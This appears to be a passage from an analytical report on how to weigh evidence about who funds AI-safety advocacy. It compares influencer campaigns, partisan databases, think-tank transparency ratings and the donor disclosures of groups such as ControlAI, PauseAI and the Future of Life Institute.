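Tyler Johnston, writing for Model Republic, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X. He identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or criticising METR. Each became much more common after Coxon's resignation. The accounts he names include those of Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the White House.

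Some of these ties are well documented. Election filings show that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future, so it is reasonable to read that group's posts as coming from an industry-funded organisation. For many other accounts, the only evidence of a tie is shared opinions. Johnston himself lists frequent posters with no known industry connections, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few critics on the left who dismiss AI fears as industry hype.

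His method also cannot show how much of the backlash the industry produced. He searched for people making particular arguments, so he was bound to find them, and a sudden rise after a post with 173 million views could come from either a coordinated campaign or an ordinary argument. Counting the same kinds of posts from supporters of AI safety would have given him a comparison. Identical wording, links to the same articles or payments through the same agency would be better signs of coordination.

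Model Republic's November follow-up, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to link to a set of mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most posts carried no label, but one disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. That disclosure is much stronger evidence of payment than similar opinions are, because it identifies a payer, while payment for the other posts remains an inference.

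The clearest evidence of instructions comes from another campaign for Build American AI. WIRED reported, and *The Influence Machine* recounts, that in April 2026 a marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 per video and supplied sample scripts about competition with China. An influencer who accepted the money and used a script was acting on the client's instructions, but the scripts do not show whether Leading the Future's donors chose the message.

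Model Republic has a position in this dispute. Its website links to the Midas Project, which the AI newsletter Obsolete describes as an industry watchdog. OpenAI was also in dispute with the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits it subpoenaed in 2025. Johnston does acknowledge that AI-safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scepticism. His data need the same checking as Bass's, and it is also worth looking up who funds the Midas Project.

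Industry-side organisations also leave questions unanswered. Transformer, which has examined the network around Public First Action, reports in *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* that it asked Innovation Council Action about a super PAC that seemed to have disappeared. A spokesperson replied that reports of the group's spending and structure were accurate and had never been about that super PAC. The reply did not show that the group had the $100 million it had announced.

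### InfluenceWatch and other partisan databases

Many of these articles start from a database built to expose political opponents. On the conservative side, InfluenceWatch is the most useful one for AI-safety funding. On the left, the Center for Media and Democracy publishes SourceWatch, which covers corporate and conservative groups in a similar way. Both are useful for finding names, taxpayer numbers and old news stories, which a reader can then use to look up the original records.

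InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* takes its 2021 figures, including assets of $537,063,467, from the institute's tax return, and they agree with the institute's audited accounts for the start of 2022. But the entry's sources date from May 2024 or earlier, and 2021 is the newest year it gives in full. By the end of 2022 the institute's net assets had fallen to $11.6 million, so anyone who quoted the 2021 figure as its wealth at that point would have overstated it by a factor of about 46.

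The entry also names the Musk Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Founders Pledge as funders without giving amounts or years. The community foundation may only have passed on someone else's gift. The entry is only a starting point, because a reader would need the sum, date and original donor for each contribution before using it as evidence.

Its section on controversies cites critics who accuse the institute of serving large technology companies, but includes no reply from the institute. The entry's writers chose which critics to include, and readers can check that choice by opening the articles in the footnotes. Those articles are safer to cite than the entry's wording, if the reader has read them.

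Databases that map whole networks need further care. Malone and Malone recommend the work of an analyst called DataRepublican, who went through more than 25 gigabytes of records and traced the donors, institutions and people that recur across the AI-safety field. Such a map can show a fiscal sponsor or a shared director that a reader would otherwise miss. But most maps draw every link the same way, whether it stands for $5,000, $50 million or a grant that ended ten years ago.

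## How AI-safety groups compare with other policy advocates

Many organisations that try to change policy keep donors' names private or depend on one rich backer, so a reader needs other groups to compare AI-safety campaigns with. The useful questions for any group are whether the public can see its total income, who its donors are and how much each gave, how old the newest figures are, and whether anyone independent has checked them. Researchers have asked versions of these questions about American opponents of climate action and about think tanks in many countries.

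### Groups that oppose climate action

The best-known study of this kind is *Institutionalizing Delay*, which Robert Brulle, a sociologist then at Drexel University, published in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2014. He listed American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed action on climate change, and took their total income from their tax returns. He then looked for payments to these groups in a database of foundation grants, compiled largely from the foundations' own returns. This gave him data on 91 organisations and 140 foundations for 2003 to 2010.

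The 91 organisations had a combined income of just over $900 million a year. Brulle traced an average of $64 million a year, about 7 per cent, to foundations. The rest came from sources his method could not identify, such as individuals, companies and membership dues paid to trade associations.

Some of the 7 per cent could be traced only to an intermediary. Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, two linked charities that run donor-advised funds for conservative and libertarian givers, supplied about 3 per cent of the foundation money in 2003 and nearly a quarter by 2010. Over the same period, traceable giving by ExxonMobil's foundation and by foundations connected with the Koch family fell. The same donors may have switched to giving anonymously, but Brulle could not confirm this from tax returns.

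The $900 million covered the organisations' whole budgets, as critics pointed out after some newspapers treated it as the yearly cost of opposing climate action. The sample included the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, which also work on tax, health care and defence, and Brulle had warned that many of the groups had several interests. Climate spending would be $90 million a year if it made up a tenth of the total and $450 million if it made up half. Tax returns don't show which is closer, because Form 990 does not break spending down by political issue. Counting RAND's whole budget as AI-safety money because it accepted Open Philanthropy grants would be the same mistake.

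In 2018 Brulle used a narrower measure, lobbying reports, to estimate that organisations had spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate between 2000 and 2016. Industries such as fossil fuels, transport and utilities outspent environmental groups and renewable-energy companies by about ten to one. Lobbying reports list the issues lobbied on, so this method avoids counting whole budgets, but it leaves out advertising and research. In *Obstructing action* (2021), Brulle, Hall and colleagues again examined foundation funding of groups that oppose climate action.

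### Ratings of think tanks

Several projects grade think tanks on how openly they report their funding. Transparify, the first international one, read think tanks' websites and awarded up to five stars. LSE (2017) explains that a think tank earned five stars by publishing each donor's name and the amount and purpose of each gift. A think tank with no stars kept all its donors secret. Transparify ranked "deceptive" think tanks lower still, because they appeared to disclose a lot while hiding major donors. Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks* (2014) covered 169 think tanks in 47 countries and gave five stars to 21, only two of them American.

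In 2017 Transparify rated 27 British think tanks and found 17 transparent and seven highly opaque or deceptive (*Which think tanks are transparent about who funds them?*). It last updated its ratings in 2018, when it counted 95 transparent think tanks (Transparify, 2018). That figure includes only those that passed, so it does not show what share of think tanks were transparent. The last three joined the list after contacting Transparify themselves.

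Volunteers started the British project Who Funds You? in 2012, and the news organisation openDemocracy took it over in 2022. openDemocracy's *Who Funds You?* (2023) graded 64 think tanks from A to E. An A required a think tank to publish its annual income, name every funder that gave £5,000 or more in the last reported year and state the exact sums. A B required names for at least 85 per cent of that money and allowed funding bands instead of exact sums. A C required names for half the money. Think tanks that named only a few funders got a D, and those that published almost nothing got an E.

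In the report's tables, 20 think tanks have an A, nine a B, four a C, 11 a D and 20 an E. The 64 think tanks raised more than £101 million, but the true total was higher because some did not publish their income. The report says in one place that 19 did not and in another that 17 did not, while its tables mark 18. The tables also list the same figure, £360,498, for the New Social Covenant Unit and IPPR Scotland, which are next to each other, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

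In Transparify's 2017 sample, 63 per cent of British think tanks had good ratings for funding transparency. In openDemocracy's 2023 sample, 45 per cent had an A or B. The drop does not show that the sector became more secretive, because openDemocracy's sample was more than twice as large and included some very small groups, one with an income of £771.

Finding the right legal entity was difficult here too. openDemocracy could not find a British company called the Adam Smith Institute, the name of a free-market think tank. Donations through the institute's website go to a charity, the Adam Smith Research Trust, so the graders used the trust's income of £180,248. The institute also has a trading company, now separately managed, with a much larger turnover.

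The Great Call Cooperative took over Who Funds You? in 2025. The site's *FAQs* acknowledges that the project cannot extensively verify what think tanks disclose, though it sometimes compares their lists with public records. In October 2026 the project agreed to add an E* grade for organisations that seem to have deliberately hidden their funding or governance. Its *The Ratings* explains that since 2024 the project has focused on the most influential and least transparent think tanks because it lacks resources, so a count of the current grades would be a poor measure of the whole sector. openDemocracy's *Who Funds You?* is an outdated copy, with ratings last updated in March 2024.

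### The Quincy Institute's American ratings

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less militarised foreign policy, rated 50 leading American think tanks in its January 2025 report *Big Ideas and Big Money*. It chose them by taking a ranking from Academic Influence, a team of academics and data scientists, and replacing the foreign organisations with American foreign-policy think tanks.

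A think tank earned one star each for publishing a donor list, updating it every year, and having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more. It earned two more stars if it published exact donation amounts, or one more if it instead sorted donors into at least four funding bands.

The summary counts nine think tanks as fully transparent, 23 as partly transparent and 18 as disclosing no donors. The main text says ten scored four or five stars but names only nine. One of the nine is the Quincy Institute, whose own employees gave it four stars. They disclose where they work, and the questions are simple enough that anyone can check the score against the institute's donor list.

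Some partly transparent think tanks disclose little about their largest gifts. The Brookings Institution took just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources in 2023. The top band for corporate members of the Council on Foreign Relations starts at $100,000, so a company that gave $10 million would be listed in the same band as one that gave $100,000.

The donation tracker behind the ratings covers foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors, but not foundations or individuals. If it included AI-safety groups, it would show almost none of their money from Coefficient Giving or Jaan Tallinn.

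The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) expanded the tracker to 75 think tanks, about 40 per cent of which disclosed no donors. It suggested that money from foreign governments and contractors might explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran. The 2025 brief had warned that the data did not imply causation, which also applies here. Several war supporters named in the 2026 update disclose no donors, so their records cannot show whether anyone with an interest in the war paid them.

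*US think tanks are the world's least transparent*, published by Responsible Statecraft, reports on a survey of 335 think tanks by On Think Tanks, which studies the sector. Of the North American think tanks that responded, 35 per cent disclose their funding sources, compared with 67 per cent in Asia and 58 per cent in Africa. In Quincy's sample, 64 per cent of American think tanks published a donor list. The survey relied on whoever replied, while Quincy chose prominent institutions, so both figures could be correct. The Quincy Institute publishes Responsible Statecraft, and a co-author of its study wrote On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), so neither article is independent commentary on Quincy's findings.

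### ControlAI and other British campaigns

Who Funds You? defines a think tank as an organisation that mainly tries to influence policy through original research and expert analysis, which would probably exclude ControlAI. Other groups that ask members of Parliament for public support are better comparisons. Three of the eight campaigns compared by lgonza and a co-author are particularly relevant, but their comparison doesn't include income or donors for any of the three.

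Zero Hour, which campaigns for the Climate and Nature Bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years with around 15 people, most of them volunteers. The Conservative Environment Network, which has 11 staff, recruits Conservative MPs to support broad environmental principles. Results UK, which campaigns against global poverty, has 23 staff and has worked with MPs and peers for about 40 years.

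Results UK is a charity, so its yearly income and spending should be public, and a charity of its size normally has to have its accounts independently checked. Zero Hour would find it as hard as ControlAI to become a charity, because it exists to get a bill passed. The Conservative Environment Network would have similar trouble because it is a network for one party's MPs. If Zero Hour and the Conservative Environment Network operate as small companies, they can leave their income and donors' names out of their public accounts, as ControlAI's British company can.

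Staff numbers give a rough idea of scale. At the £60,000 per employee assumed earlier for a London policy group, Results UK's payroll would be about £1.4 million and the Conservative Environment Network's about £660,000. ControlAI's would be £540,000 to £900,000, although some of its staff work abroad. A similar estimate for Zero Hour would be meaningless because of its volunteers.

Some campaigns have even less to file. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group, a faction of Conservative MPs, had no staff and benefited from the media network of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, which had argued against climate policy for 13 years. A group like this may have no accounts, so anyone looking for the cost of its work would have to examine the foundation's accounts.

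British lobbying records are incomplete. The register of consultant lobbyists covers outside firms that lobby for clients, but not an organisation's own staff. lgonza and a co-author found 12 AI organisations with registered lobbying firms. ControlAI does not appear because it does its own lobbying, and neither do the in-house teams at large AI companies. Ministers publish their meetings with outside organisations, but MPs do not have to, so most of ControlAI's more than 160 meetings with parliamentarians would be missing from official records.

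### A technology think tank and a European fund

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that seeks to speed up American technological progress, counts AI among its largest programmes. On 6 January 2026, it reported 2025 revenue of around $20 million (FAI, 2026). This was published much sooner than a tax return would be, but the figures are preliminary and unaudited.

FAI had more than 150 donors in 2025. Foundations and nonprofits supplied 56 per cent of the money, industry and venture capital 31 per cent (about $6 million), and individuals 13 per cent. FAI names ten foundations but does not give the amounts. It says several leading AI developers sponsored its gala but does not name them.

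The median gift was $25,000 and the average was $145,000, so most of the money came from large gifts. If there were about 150 donors, the 75 smallest donors gave at most $1.9 million in total, and the other half gave about 90 per cent of the money. These figures don't show whether any one donor gave $500,000 or $5 million. FAI's list also includes the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so it may leave out some original donors.

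The European AI & Society Fund mainly supports work on existing harms from AI, such as discrimination and the market power of large technology companies. According to the web page for its *Annual report 2025*, the fund and its 17 funding partners supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. The page does not give the amounts. Because several partners contribute to the fund, listing it as a donor does not show whose money a grantee received. The funding of advocates who focus on present harms can therefore be as hard to trace as that of advocates who warn of extinction.

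### Where AI-safety groups disclose more

The table applies the five questions to the groups above and to three AI-safety organisations from earlier sections.

| Group | Total income | Donors | Sums | Age of figures | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 American groups opposing climate action | In tax returns | Foundations, about 7% of income | For foundation grants | 2003–2010 | Academic study of tax records |
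| 64 British think tanks | 46 published it, by the tables | Most by value at 29 | Exact at 20 | 2021 or later, at the 2023 audit | Outside graders, without full verification |
| 50 American think tanks | In most tax returns | 32 published lists | Often in bands | 2019–2023 | Quincy's ratings, including its own |
| Results UK | In charity accounts | Some likely in accounts | For some restricted gifts | Yearly accounts | Auditor or examiner |
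| Zero Hour and Conservative Environment Network, if small companies | Can be left out | Voluntary | Voluntary | Balance sheet yearly | Usually no audit |
| FAI | Around $20m | Ten foundations named | No | 2025, published in days | Unaudited |
| European AI & Society Fund | Not on its annual report page | Number of partners only, on that page | No | 2025 | None mentioned there |
| ControlAI | American return due for 2025; British income can be left out | Only the British company, in a German register | Within a range | 2025 | No audit found |
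| PauseAI | €715,000, period unclear | About 93% by value | Yes | December 2025 | None on its donor page |
| Future of Life Institute | $45.2m in contributions | One foundation gave 99.9% | Yes | 2025, available in six months | Auditors |

AI-safety funding is unusually visible from the donors' side because the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving publish lists of their grants. Brulle, by contrast, had to find grants in records derived from tax returns, and those grants covered only a small part of the income of the groups he studied. Some donors outside AI safety also publish their grants. The Hewlett Foundation, which has funded FAI, has a public grant database, so a reader may be able to find a sum there that FAI left out.

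PauseAI's donor page would get at least three of Quincy's five stars, one for publishing a list and two for giving exact sums. It could get more if PauseAI updates the list every year and none of its anonymous donors gave $10,000. Under the British criteria, PauseAI might still get a B with 7 per cent of its money from anonymous donors. But the graders would need to know its annual income, and the €715,000 may cover more than one year, so it could get a D instead.

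In their official filings, AI-safety groups disclose no more than other groups with the same legal form, whether they are 501(c)(4)s or small British companies. Groups that publish more than the law requires do so voluntarily and can stop.

The table should not be read as a ranking, because the groups were selected on different criteria. Brulle selected groups for their position on climate policy, Quincy for their prominence, and Who Funds You? for their research on British policy. The AI-safety groups were chosen partly because they left enough records to discuss, so those with fewer records are missing. The 2023 audit also predates most of the AI-safety accounts used here. A fair ranking would need groups of similar size and legal form, all checked for the same financial year.

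### Whether dependence on a few donors is unusual

Policy organisations often depend on one source of funding. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank on philosophy and governance, gets all its money from the Nicolas Berggruen Charitable Trust. The Quincy Institute found that the US government gave RAND more than $1.4 billion between 2019 and 2023. In Britain, the Institute for Fiscal Studies gets about half its income from public-sector research grants and another fifth from government departments, according to openDemocracy.

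Smaller advocacy groups can also have concentrated funding. openDemocracy found that the Global Warming Policy Foundation received 45 per cent of its income between 2017 and 2022 from American donors, through its American affiliate, though the affiliate may have collected this money from many people. Groups outside AI safety also have donors on their boards. Three directors of Reform Scotland, for example, have repeatedly given it money.

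Policy advocates commonly rely heavily on one funder, and the Future of Life Institute's reliance on the Lightcone Foundation and Epoch AI's on Coefficient Giving are at the high end of that pattern. Organisations that fund election campaigns can be just as dependent on a few large donors. For example, two groups of donors provided almost all the money for Leading the Future's main committee.

The AI-safety field as a whole appears unusually exposed to the choices of one funder. Coefficient supplied roughly 72 per cent of the 2025 giving in Manifund's table of AI-safety funders, which covers research as well as advocacy. In Brulle's study of opponents of climate action, the largest source of foundation grants was Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, which together supplied about 14 per cent over the eight years and distributed money for many donors. However, Brulle could identify the source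 of only 7 per cent of the opponents' income. A few individuals or companies could have supplied much of the rest, so their funding may have been more concentrated than the 14 per cent figure suggests.

Quincy's transparency ratings do not measure how much a group depends on a single donor. Quincy rated the Berggruen Institute fully transparent, even though one trust could close it by withdrawing its funding. A campaign with 200 anonymous donors who each gave $10,000 would lose a star under Quincy's rules, but any one of those donors would find it much harder to control.
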